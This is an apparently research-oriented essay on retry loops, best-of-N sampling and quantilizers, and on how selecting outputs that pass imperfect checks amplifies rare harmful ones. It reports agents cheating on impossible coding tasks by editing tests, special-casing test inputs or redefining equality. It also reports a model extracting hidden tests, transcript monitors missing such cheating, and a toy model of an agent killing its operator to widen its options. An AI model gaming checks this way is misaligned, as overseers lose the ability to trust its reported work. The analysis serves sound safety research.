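A loop that stops after one attempt returns a program for 67 per cent of the tasks, and 16 per cent of those programs are wrong. A loop with no limit returns a program for every task, and 28 per cent are wrong. Just over half of the programs that needed at least one retry are wrong.

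Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong program does. Suppose a correct program has a value of 1, a wrong one has a value of -1, and computing is free. The second attempt is slightly more likely to yield a correct program than a wrong one, so it is worth making. The third isn't more likely to, so the loop should stop after two. If a wrong program has a value of -2, the loop should stop after one attempt. If it has a value of -10, the programmer does better not to use the model at all.

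### Experiments with models from 2024 and earlier

Stroebl and colleagues tested the same reasoning on real samples, using HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of simple programming tasks. They used the original tests as the check, and extended versions with many more tests to decide whether a program was really correct. Most models produced at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. Command Light, a weak model, produced 1,000 for each HumanEval task because its programs so often failed the original tests.

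Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more likely to fail the extended ones. This limits how much retrying can help a weak model, because even with unlimited attempts it is only as accurate as its accepted outputs. If a stronger model is right more often than that on its first attempt, the weaker model can't match it by retrying. Even with unlimited retries, several of the models would be less accurate than a single answer from GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024.

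To find the best number of attempts, the researchers took 200 samples per HumanEval task and replayed the retry loop 1,000 times with the samples in random order. A correct program earned 1 point, a false positive lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a run with no passing program scored 0. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama models in the main comparison. At other penalties, it was often below ten and sometimes zero.

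These figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and today's models would solve nearly all of these tasks at the first attempt. False positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, for which the best limit on attempts was often much higher. Nobody explained this difference. The researchers also did not claim to know what a false positive would cost a real company, which would differ greatly between a throwaway script and a security system.

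Test quality mattered at least as much as the model. Much of the difference between weak and strong models came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

The researchers read ten false positives and found ordinary mistakes instead of exploits. In one task, the program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. False positives were also worse in ways that no test measured, such as ignoring the naming style specified in the prompt. An output that passes a check despite one flaw may therefore have others too.

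### Stronger models and fixed checks

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports an apparently opposite result, that wrong programs from stronger models pass the HumanEval tests more often. The rate rises from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31 per cent for GPT-4o, and ranking 17 models by this rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The pattern also holds on MBPP and on CodeContests, a set of competition problems.

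The two results can't contradict each other, since Iyengar used the HumanEval and MBPP samples that Stroebl and colleagues had published. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that are accepted, which is the numerator of the pass ratio. Iyengar describes the result as a replication of theirs, but the two papers use "false positive rate" for these different quantities, which move in opposite directions as models improve.

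Both can be true. Suppose, with invented accuracies, that Vicuna-7B writes a correct program in 100 of 1,000 attempts and GPT-4o in 900, and that every correct program passes.

| Model | Correct programs | Wrong programs | Wrong programs that pass | Accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 100 | 900 | 13.5 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 900 | 100 | 31 | 3% |

GPT-4o's errors are about 20 times as likely to pass as Vicuna's, but it makes so few of them that its accepted programs are still more reliable. The higher pass rate offsets most of the benefit of making fewer errors. If GPT-4o's errors passed as rarely as Vicuna's, one accepted program in 600 would be wrong, instead of one in 30.

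A likely reason is that a weak model's failures include a lot of code that does not work at all, which any test catches. A strong model's remaining failures tend to be programs that work on everything except a few unusual inputs, and these are harder for the same test suite to catch.

The effect can disappear when the check's threshold is adjusted for each model. Iyengar compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 using the scores that 19 reward models gave to their answers to mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's with 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90 per cent of its correct answers passed, this happened with only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give. Unit tests have no adjustable threshold, so someone who moves a retry loop to a better model needs to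 measure the tests' error rates again.

Asking more judges doesn't always lower the pass ratio either, because a majority vote doesn't help when most of the judges are wrong about the same answers. Iyengar studied eight language models acting as judges. On 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking a majority vote of nine judgements instead of a single one raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1 to 95.5 per cent and of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, so the pass ratio rose slightly, from 0.54 to 0.56. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and the same vote cut the pass ratio by about 30 per cent.

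### When the check is wrong

Sometimes a mistake in the check prevents any honest output from passing. The denominator of the pass ratio is then zero, and every accepted output is bad, however rare bad outputs are under the base distribution.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built such checks on purpose. They started from 349 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which involve repairing real software projects, and 103 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. For each task, a language model changed the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. One version changes a single expected result. For example, the correct count in one problem is 2, but the altered test requires 3. The other version adds a test that contradicts an existing one.

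The prompt told the agents to follow the instructions, to stop if a test was faulty, and never to edit the tests. Any pass therefore counts as cheating, whatever the model's reasoning was. Agents passed in four ways. Some edited the tests, and some wrote code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. Others wrote code that counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly, or redefined equality so that a value could equal two different strings at once.

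The next table gives the cheating rates for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The figures in the last column hold if a retry loop reruns the agent until an output passes, and each run is independent and has the same chance of cheating.

| Tasks and conditions | Runs in which GPT-5 cheated | Average runs until the loop returns a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, one changed result | 76% | 1.3 |
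| SWE-bench, contradictory tests | 54% | 1.9 |
| The same, with a way to report the problem and quit | 9% | 11 |
| LiveCodeBench, one changed result | 2.9% | 34 |
| LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests, loosest prompts | 92% | 1.1 |
| The same, strictest prompt | 1% | 100 |

The large differences between rows matter a great deal to someone who runs the agent once, but a retry loop with no attempt limit eventually produces a cheat in every row. The strict prompt adds about 99 runs before this happens. The quantilizer's bound gives no protection here because the pass rate equals the cheating rate, so b/α equals 1.

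Zhong and colleagues let the agent end a run by sending a fixed phrase asking for human help. This protects the user only if the loop accepts this phrase as an answer and stops. A script that counts the phrase as another failure and draws again would discard, on average, about ten warnings or failed runs and then return a solution that cheats.

Hiding the tests from the agent reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also made agents worse at ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only was a compromise that helped most with Claude models, which usually cheated by editing the tests, but it did not prevent agents from writing code to recognize a particular test. Having a second model read the transcripts was a weaker safeguard. It caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the competition problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench, where it missed a forbidden change that one agent had described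 as preserving "backward compatibility".

Averaged over the models, showing agents the results of failed submissions raised the success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 per cent, but it also raised the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33 to 38 per cent. Loops that revise after each error have a similar feedback step, which independent draws lack.

Some of the benchmark's altered tests have unintended faults. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained with rewards for misbehaviour, leaves out 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because their altered test files don't work. A file may not compile, for example. A broken file can make cheating harder, but it can also make an innocent repair look like cheating, so the original cheating rates could be too low or too high.

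### Newer measurements

Newer models still cheat on impossible tasks, though they differ widely in how often. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes a test conducted in September and October 2026 on 20 impossible coding tasks. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of its 120 attempts. Across three models, 264 attempts involved cheating, and the model clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of them.

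The same study asked the models about 200 written dilemmas, and GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut. Across all the models, their written answers about shortcuts were only weakly related to how often they took them, though five models are too few to be conclusive. Observing a model at work is therefore a better way to estimate its base rate of cheating than asking it.

*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) looks for suspicious behaviour by eight models on 20 tasks, with three runs for each pair. More models made such attempts on tasks at the edge of what they could do, and the two tasks with no attempts were among those with the most consistent scores. Zhong and colleagues had instead found that agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks, possibly because hard ones left less time to find a way around the tests. A retry loop that meets both patterns would have trouble both with hard tasks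 and with easy tasks whose checks are broken.

According to *Coding or Cheating?*, recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking (gaining a high score without doing the task) that users reported earlier. The result is encouraging, but the test covered only Claude Opus 4.8 on 20 tasks and can't rule out a reward hacking rate of a few per cent. A loop that makes hundreds of draws per task could still produce an output that hacks the reward.

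### How cheating changes a measurement of ability

A model's apparent ability can depend on how evaluators treat such passes. METR (2026), an organization that tests advanced AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts an improvement in the score as cheating if it comes from a bug in the test environment or from a method that the task forbids.

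Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model in its standard setup. In one task, the model made intermediate submissions containing code that revealed details of the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
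| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged from other evidence that Sol was not far more capable than rival models, which makes the largest figure especially hard to believe. METR also warns that cheating rates depend on the wording of the prompt and the task.

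For the middle row, METR left out the cheating attempts. That left it with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, because it had classed every attempt at them as cheating. If a programmer reran Sol on one of these tasks and accepted whatever passed the automatic score, the result would probably be a cheat too. Honest success may be possible on such a task, but it is too rare to show up in a handful of attempts.

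### Plans that meet an ambitious specification

The bad outputs discussed so far have mostly been broken or dishonest programs. The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger makes a more pessimistic argument about goals far beyond ordinary work, such as curing cancer. He holds that most plans that would achieve such a goal are unsafe, and may even involve killing everyone.

If he is right, neither a quantilizer nor a retry loop is safe for such a goal. Even the most cautious quantilizer that still meets the specification returns a random plan from those that meet it, and most of those plans would be dangerous. The argument for this is called *instrumental convergence*. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a plan that begins by seizing them is more likely to succeed than a similar plan that doesn't, which means it has a high pass ratio in the odds formula.

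What "most plans" are like depends on the base distribution. Plans that respect human interests may be a tiny minority of all the plans that someone could write down. Human researchers would propose very few plans that begin with seizing power, but also very few that would cure cancer outright, so a low base rate of dangerous plans doesn't settle whether an accepted plan would be safe. Jermyn raised the same difficulty about hard problems in chemistry.

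Suppose, as an invented example, that one draw in a billion is a plan to seize enormous resources, and that one such plan in 100 leads to a cure. Suppose also that one draw in a trillion is an ordinary research plan that leads to a cure. Dangerous plans would then outnumber ordinary ones ten to one among those that pass the threshold, even though a single draw is almost certainly harmless.

If the goal is instead a modest improvement to an existing drug, and one ordinary plan in 1,000 achieves it, then at most about one passing plan in a million is dangerous, because dangerous plans are still one draw in a billion. The argument is therefore strongest for goals that ordinary work almost never reaches. Nobody has measured these frequencies for a goal like curing cancer, so the claim remains a judgement about what successful plans would look like.

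### The brick tower

A toy model shows how a harmful act can take over as a task gets longer, even if safety training has made the act extremely rare. An agent builds a tower with a human operator nearby, and it passes only if it places a brick at each of N steps. At every step it chooses at random among four actions:

- It places a normal brick with probability 1/4.
- It places a wobbly brick with probability 1/4.
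- It kills the operator and also places a normal brick, with probability p.
- It does nothing with probability 1/2 − p.

Suppose first that wobbly bricks do no damage. At each step, the agent places a brick without killing anyone with probability 1/2, and allowing killing raises the probability of placing a brick to 1/2 + p. The chance that nobody dies in a passing run of N steps is therefore 1/(1 + 2p)ᴺ. If p is 10⁻²⁰, a passing run needs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ steps before it is more likely than not to include a killing. A killing helps the agent at only one step and doesn't affect later ones, so ordinary safety training is enough.

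Now suppose the operator is clumsy and will knock over the tower if it contains a wobbly brick. While the operator is alive, only normal bricks are any use. Once the operator is dead, wobbly bricks are just as good. The probability of finishing the tower without a killing is

(1/4)ᴺ

and the probability of finishing it with the first killing at step k is

(1/4)ᵏ⁻¹ × p × (1/2 + p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

because the agent needs a normal brick at each earlier step but can use any brick afterwards. Dividing the second expression by the first gives 4p(2 + 4p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. Adding this up over every possible k gives the odds of a killing in a run that passes:

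odds = 4p × [(2 + 4p)ᴺ − 1] / (1 + 4p)

When p is tiny, this is just under 4p × 2ᴺ, so each extra brick doubles the odds. The table uses p = 10⁻²⁰. Its last column gives the bound, which is the base harm (the probability of a killing in one unselected run) divided by the pass rate.

| Bricks | Pass rate | Passing runs with a killing | Limit from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in a million | 4 in 10¹⁷ | 1 in 10¹³ |
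| 31 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 1 in 12 billion | No limit |
| 64 | 5 × 10⁻³⁹ | 42% | No limit |
| 65 | 2 × 10⁻³⁹ | 60% | No limit |
| 75 | 10⁻⁴² | 99.9% | No limit |

At 31 bricks, the bound no longer rules anything out, although the actual risk is still negligible. At 65 bricks, a killing becomes more likely than not. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, safety training would have to reduce p to about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to keep the probability of a killing below one half.

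The doubling comes from the assumption that the harmful act permanently widens the set of actions that work. Other versions of the model share this assumption and behave similarly. If the agent can kill the operator only at the first step, the odds exceed 1:1 at 66 bricks instead of 65. If each wobbly brick brings the tower down only one time in ten, the odds don't exceed 1:1 until 826 bricks, but the growth is still exponential. The model's defenders compare the killing to an AI system copying itself onto 1,000 servers, since the copies keep creating new options for as long as they run.

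The tower differs from real tasks in that the agent chooses independently at each step, nobody intervenes after the killing, and the check covers only the bricks. A check that rejected every run with a killing would solve the problem in the model. But Bensinger is concerned about harmful acts that an overseer would not recognize in time, and a classifier for those would have to be extremely reliable to offset odds that double at each step.

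In practice, a retry loop that draws complete runs could not reach the dangerous part of the table. At 65 bricks it would need about 5 × 10³⁸ attempts on average, which would take a computer making a trillion attempts a second more than a billion times the age of the universe. The dangerous part matters for systems that can reach such rare outputs with less computation, perhaps through repeated training that imitates accepted outputs.

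When p is small, a killing becomes as likely as not at a pass rate near 32p². A loop that can make about 30,000 attempts reaches that pass rate only if p is around one in 1,000, which corresponds to a tower of eight bricks. At that value of p, about one unselected run in 125 contains a killing, and 500 test runs would have about a 98% chance of revealing at least one.

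## Attempt limits, best-of-N and thresholds set by rank

Most retry loops stop after a fixed number of failures, the *attempt limit* K, because every draw costs money. The attempt limit also limits the expected harm, even when so few outputs can pass that the bound of 1/α is too large to be useful.

### Giving up after K failures

Suppose the loop returns nothing when all K draws fail. The probability of returning a passing output y is the same sum as before, except that it ends at draw K:

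P(y) × [1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)ᴷ⁻¹] = P(y) × (1 − (1 − α)ᴷ)/α

The density ratio is therefore (1 − (1 − α)ᴷ)/α, which equals the sum 1 + (1 − α) + … + (1 − α)ᴷ⁻¹. This sum has K terms, none above 1, so the ratio is at most K. It is also at most 1/α, the ratio for a loop with no attempt limit. The expected harm of one call to the loop is then at most the base harm times the smaller of K and 1/α.

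In the earlier example of the slow program, with a threshold of 8x and K at 100, the loop returns a tampered program about once in 10,000 calls, an honest one about once in a million, and otherwise nothing. The expected harm per call is therefore about 1 in 10,000, as the limit of K implies. The limit reduces the number of programs the loop returns, but about 99 per cent of those are tampered, the same share as with no limit.

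The limit protects someone who runs the loop once and keeps the old program if nothing comes back, but not someone who wants to know whether to trust a program that has just passed. It also weakens with every call, since m calls can make mK draws. A script that calls this loop every night for a year makes 36,500 draws and has a 3.6 per cent chance of returning a tampered program during that year. A programmer who keeps calling it until something comes back has removed the limit.

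A limit helps a lot when tasks differ in difficulty. In the earlier mix of 99 easy tasks for every very hard one, setting K to 100 cuts the hard task's density ratio from 100,000 to about 100 and the average ratio from about 1,002 to about 3. But the loop then answers only one in 1,000 of the hard tasks.

An attempt limit helps much less when bad outputs are common. GPT-5 cheated in 2.9 per cent of runs on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks. At that rate, a loop limited to ten attempts would return a cheat in about a quarter of its calls and nothing in the rest.

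### Falling back on a draw that failed

Some programs have to return something, so after K failed draws they return the last draw or the best one so far. Whatever rule makes the final choice, the probability of returning y is still at most K × P(y), because y can be returned only if it was among the K draws. Replacing K with the mean number of draws gives a tighter limit, as it does for the loop that lowers its threshold.

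With a fallback, every call in the 8x example returns a program, and the share of returned programs that are tampered drops from 99 per cent to about one in 10,000, the same as the harm per call. Falling back on the best draw is more useful than falling back on the last, and tampering is no more likely. In about 63 calls out of 100, the best draw is an honest program that runs at least 1.5 times as fast. The script should still record whether the returned program passed, or the user may mistake a failure for a success.

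### Best-of-N against a retry loop

If the threshold is so high that nothing passes, a loop that falls back on its best draw is simply best-of-N: it draws N outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Let u be an output's percentile, meaning the share of draws from P that score lower, and suppose there are no ties. Best-of-N returns an output at percentile u when one of the N draws produces it and the other N − 1 all score lower. This gives a density ratio of

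N × uᴺ⁻¹

which rises smoothly to N at the very top. A retry loop with a pass rate of 1/N has a ratio of N for every output in the top 1/N and zero below it.

The mean of u under best-of-N is N/(N + 1). The loop's percentile is uniform over the top 1/N, so its mean is the midpoint of that range, 1 − 1/(2N). The KL divergence is the mean logarithm of the density ratio. For best-of-N, log u has a mean of −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

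| Measure | Best-of-N | At N = 100 | Loop with pass rate 1/N | At N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of draws | N every time | 100 | N on average | 100 |
| Largest density ratio | N | 100 | N | 100 |
| Average density ratio | N²/(2N − 1) | 50 | N | 100 |
| Mean percentile | N/(N + 1) | 0.990 | 1 − 1/(2N) | 0.995 |
| KL divergence from P | log N − (N − 1)/N | 3.6 | log N | 4.6 |

For the same number of draws and the same largest density ratio, the loop gets better scores than best-of-N, as expected from Taylor's result about the best rule under a cap on that ratio. Best-of-100 returns an output from outside the top 1 per cent in about 37 runs out of 100, and the loop never does. A loop with a pass rate of 2/(N + 1) matches the mean percentile of best-of-N with about half the draws and half the largest density ratio.

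Best-of-N is no safer than the loop against a rare exploit with the top score, despite its lower KL divergence. The tampered program appears among 100 draws about once in 10,000 runs, and best-of-100 then returns it. The loop with a pass rate of 1 in 100 returns it equally often.

Best-of-N has two practical advantages over a fixed threshold. A program can make all the draws at once, and the cap on the density ratio for best-of-N is N for every prompt, whereas the cap for a fixed threshold changes with the pass rate.

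With a pass/fail check, best-of-N with random tie-breaking has the same output distribution as a loop that accepts the first passing output and returns its last draw if all N attempts fail. Both return a random passing output if at least one of the N draws would pass, and a random failing output otherwise. The loop can stop early, so it may need fewer draws.

### A random choice from the top of a batch

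The cap for best-of-N rises with the number of draws, so a programmer who buys more computing also accepts more risk. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, separate the two. They choose a cap M and penalize a policy for any probability it places above M times the base. For a policy that returns y with probability Q(y), the excess is

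𝓔_M = Σ max(Q(y) − M × P(y), 0)

With scores between 0 and R_max, their policy maximizes the expected score minus R_max × 𝓔_M. They prove that this policy samples from P restricted to outputs at or above the (1 − 1/M) quantile of the score. A fraction 1/M of draws from P reach that level, so it is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

The size of the penalty explains the result. Moving probability from one output to another changes the expected score by at most R_max per unit moved. The penalty for each unit above the cap is also R_max, so exceeding the cap never improves the penalized score. The remaining problem is to maximize the expected score with a density ratio of at most M, and Taylor's solution is the quantilizer. Sriraman and Block do not cite Taylor. They describe the policy as a regularized form of best-of-N and are motivated by a different concern, errors in a learned reward model.

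Their method for sampling from it draws N outputs, keeps the top N/M of them (rounded up), and returns one of these uniformly at random. When N equals M, this is ordinary best-of-N. With M at 100 and N at 10,000, the method picks at random from the top 100. A batch of that size contains a tampered program about 1 per cent of the time, and the random choice then selects it 1 time in 100, so the risk of returning it is about 1 in 10,000. Best-of-10,000 would return the tampered program in about 1 per cent of runs.

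The cap of M holds exactly for every N, because each draw has at most an M/N chance of being returned. The match with the quantilizer is only approximate. With M at 100, the method picks an output from outside the top 1 per cent in about 37 per cent of runs when N is 100, 12.5 per cent when N is 1,000 and 4 per cent when N is 10,000. These misses lower the score a little but don't affect the harm bound. Sriraman and Block state that the two distributions differ by at most 1/N in total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other, but this limit is too low.

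Sriraman and Block judge a method by its *win rate*, the probability that its output is truly better than an independent draw from P, with ties counted as half. The scorer's error, ε, is the average disagreement between the scorer and the truth over which of two random draws is better. Their Theorem 5 compares the method with any other policy π. Up to a constant factor, the win rate of π exceeds that of the method by at most

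𝓔_M(π) + M × ε + 1/N

The middle term is the loss from reward hacking. It contains M but not N, so more draws cannot increase it. In the matching theorem for best-of-N, the term is N × ε × log(1/ε). If the scorer has an ε of 0.001, that term is about 7 for 1,000 draws, which is too large to guarantee anything. With the same ε and an M of 10, the middle term is 0.01 for any number of draws.

A method with a small cap M can't match a policy π that relies on outputs far rarer under P than under π, and the term 𝓔_M(π) is large for such a policy. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N to remain the usual method, because someone still has to choose M. They prove that it achieves the best possible win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

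We can conclude little about rare and severe harm from that result. A tampered program and an honest program that is slightly too slow both lose a comparison with an ordinary draw, and the two losses count equally in the win rate. The cap on the density ratio protects against the rare harm, through Taylor's bound, and would do so even if the theorem about win rates were false.

### A penalty on the average ratio

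Huang and colleagues view best-of-N less favourably because they measure success by the expected true reward and the scorer's error by its mean square. By these measures, best-of-N provably gets worse once N passes a critical value. Even with the best N, it is guaranteed to match the best possible method only if the density ratio of the policy it is compared with is bounded everywhere. If that policy can have an average density ratio of up to C, for any C of at least 16, every method can fall short of it by ¼√(C × the scorer's mean squared error).

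The paper's own method, InferenceTimePessimism, applies a penalty proportional to the chi-squared divergence (the average density ratio minus 1) from P. It then uses a form of rejection sampling to draw from the resulting distribution. Its performance reaches the best possible level and does not decline as N grows.

Maximizing the expected score minus a chi-squared penalty gives a density ratio that is zero below a cut-off and rises linearly with the score above it. An exploit with an extreme score therefore gets a higher ratio than an honest output that only just qualifies, whereas a quantilizer gives both the same ratio. This difference could matter a great deal in the speed-up example, where one reading can be 1,000 and the others are below 10.

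Adam Block co-wrote both papers, and the second partly revises the first. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which the chi-squared method's win rate falls short of that of sampling above the quantile by an arbitrarily large factor. They also note that, in practice, well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the chi-squared method, either producing higher quality or needing fewer samples.

### How often more draws make the result worse

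In theory, the true quality of best-of-N can rise with N, fall, or rise and then fall. It can also rise, fall and rise again if average true reward drops near the top of the scorer's range but recovers at the very top. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the curve of quality against N has no more turns than a plot of average true reward against the score's percentile. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that quality changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, which is incorrect.

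Gui and colleagues have the broadest evidence on how common the decline is with real scorers. They used public data with 32 answers per prompt to test 13 reward models on five kinds of task, including mathematics, science questions and programming. For each of the 65 combinations of model and task, they compared the correctness of the four top-scoring answers with the average for all 32.

This comparison happens to test a quantilizer, because choosing at random among the top four of 32 answers is Sriraman and Block's method with M at 8. This method would have done worse than a single random answer in only six of the 65 combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of programming tasks with extended tests.

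Four of the six reward models also showed a clear loss with best-of-N. One of them, Eurus-RM-7B, did best at N = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points of correctness by N = 32. The other three made results worse as soon as N exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 points. The largest of these models, Nemotron-340B, was among the three, so size alone did not prevent the loss.

These numbers are reassuring about moderate selection, but a pool of 32 answers cannot show what happens under stronger selection. Gui and colleagues point out that a fault confined to the top fraction δ of outputs is very hard to detect until N is around 1/δ. A test with 32 answers would almost never include the tampered program.

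In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used up to 512 draws from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and scored them with the OASST reward model. They also tested a penalty for unusual answers. A second network is trained to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and a large prediction error on a new answer lowers its score.

| Test | Best-of-N at its best N | Best-of-512 | Best-of-512 with the penalty |
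|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% |

The network had trained only on answers to school mathematics problems. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error gave 22.1 per cent at 512 draws, better than any method that used the reward model's score, so using the score apparently made the selection worse there. Yu and colleagues consider the chi-squared method too conservative because it penalizes all departures from P alike, including those towards better answers. Their own penalty does not cap the density ratio, though, so Taylor's bound applies to it only through the limit that N places on that ratio.

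Two further studies deliberately gave the scorer faults. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the true reward equal to the score, except near the top, where higher scores meant lower true reward. They compared best-of-N with *soft best-of-N*, which chooses among the N draws at random, with probabilities that increase with the score. When the fault was confined to the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-N achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than best-of-N from about 50 draws onward.

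In a more natural test, small reward models trained to imitate a larger one selected from 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Some of the small models showed the same rise and fall. Tuning N or the softness avoided the decline, but this requires true scores for a sample of answers.

The other study, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used a robot model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. In a simulated environment, the model proposed up to 75 short movements every five control steps. A verifier predicted the result of each movement in its own simulation and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers put errors into the verifier, either by adding noise to the positions of objects or by making its simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They ran each of 60 test cases ten times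 per setting.

| Test | Draws per decision | Task completed safely | Runs that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, perfect verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All cases, faulty verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Hardest human-safety cases, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

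Overall, taking 75 draws gave slightly better results than taking one, even with a faulty verifier. Khattar and colleagues chose the cases in the last two rows to show the harm. The banana result comes from ten runs per setting.

Their most useful result for retry loops comes from a stricter rule, which discards every movement that the verifier predicts to be unsafe, takes the remaining one with the most progress, and does nothing if none remains. When they applied it to saved decisions under position noise, it chose a movement that was actually unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates. More candidates gave the rule more chances to find an unsafe movement that looked safe and scored well.

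A first-accepted sampler would take the first movement that passed the safety check, without comparing progress. The risk in a movement it accepts would be the same whether the limit was five or 75. Some of the increase from 95 to 161 would probably remain, because with more candidates, more decisions have at least one movement that passes. The comparison still shows that the step after a check matters, because choosing the highest score among the outputs that pass reintroduces maximization within that set.

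Softer selection helped here too. At 75 draws, soft best-of-N raised safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent with the weak arm and from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent with the over-responsive arm, each at its best setting. The gain under position noise was only about one point.

### Stopping when another draw costs too much

So far N and K have been numbers that someone picks. The economist Martin Weitzman studied a problem in which the cost of searching determines when to stop. A person can open boxes one at a time, paying a fee for each, and keep the best prize found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies this problem to language models, treating each draw as a box and its score as the prize.

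Let v be the reward of one draw and k its cost. The *fair-cap value*, τ, is the threshold at which one more draw is expected to exceed τ by exactly its cost:

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = k

If the reward distribution is known and every draw comes from it, the best policy is a retry loop that takes the first draw with a reward of at least τ, a fixed threshold. The more resources each draw uses, the lower the threshold is.

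The cost also keeps the pass rate from falling too far. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R and τ is not negative. A draw adds to the average on the left only if it passes, and then it adds at most R. The average is therefore at most αR, so k ≤ αR and

α ≥ k/R

The density ratio is at most R/k, so the expected harm is at most R/k times the base harm. If k, the reward deducted for each draw, is a thousandth of R, the highest possible reward, then no output becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as under P. When τ is negative, every output passes and the loop returns an ordinary draw from P.

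The protection depends on a sensible R. Suppose the speed-up programmer counts the timer's reading as the reward, a tampered timer reads 1,000x, and a draw costs 0.0005 in the same units. The fair-cap value is then 500x. Only a tampered program passes this threshold. One turns up once in a million draws and exceeds the threshold by 500, so the expected excess is 0.0005, which equals the cost of a draw. The search appears worthwhile under this reward because a million draws cost 500 and a tampered program scores 1,000, so the loop would keep drawing until it found a tampered program and would return one every time.

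Capping the reward removes the reason to hold out for an impossible result. Suppose the programmer counts any reading above 10x as 10x. By the formula, the pass rate is at least 1 in 20,000, so the risk of tampering is at most 2 per cent. The actual risk is lower. The expected excess over 2x is at most about 0.0002, which is less than the cost of a draw, so the fair-cap value is below 2x and the risk is under 1 per cent.

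In practice, nobody knows the reward distribution in advance. Kalayci and colleagues found that typical rewards differ widely from one prompt to another, so a fixed threshold on the raw reward would suit some prompts and not others. They therefore express each reward relative to an estimated 99th percentile for its prompt, and stop when the best draw so far exceeds a cautious estimate of the fair-cap value. In tests on two sets of prompts, this matched the reward of best-of-N with 15 to 35 per cent fewer draws.

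In *BEACON*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) assume that rewards follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. Their program estimates both from three draws and updates the estimates after each further draw. It stops when the expected gain from another draw no longer justifies the extra computation, or after 32 draws, and returns the best one. On mathematics problems, the language model Qwen2.5-7B answered 54.0 per cent correctly with an average of 6.5 draws, compared with 55.2 per cent for best-of-32.

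Both methods can return an earlier draw, so they are not first-accepted samplers. But stopping depends only on the draws already made, so the density ratio for any prompt is at most the mean number of draws for that prompt. Averaged over the mathematics problems, this limit falls from 32 to 6.5. The researchers wanted to save computing, but stopping early also tightens the limit on harm. However, Wan and colleagues draw more when rewards vary widely, so the limit is loosest on prompts where a few draws score far above the rest, and some of those high scores may be exploits.

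### Inspecting what passes

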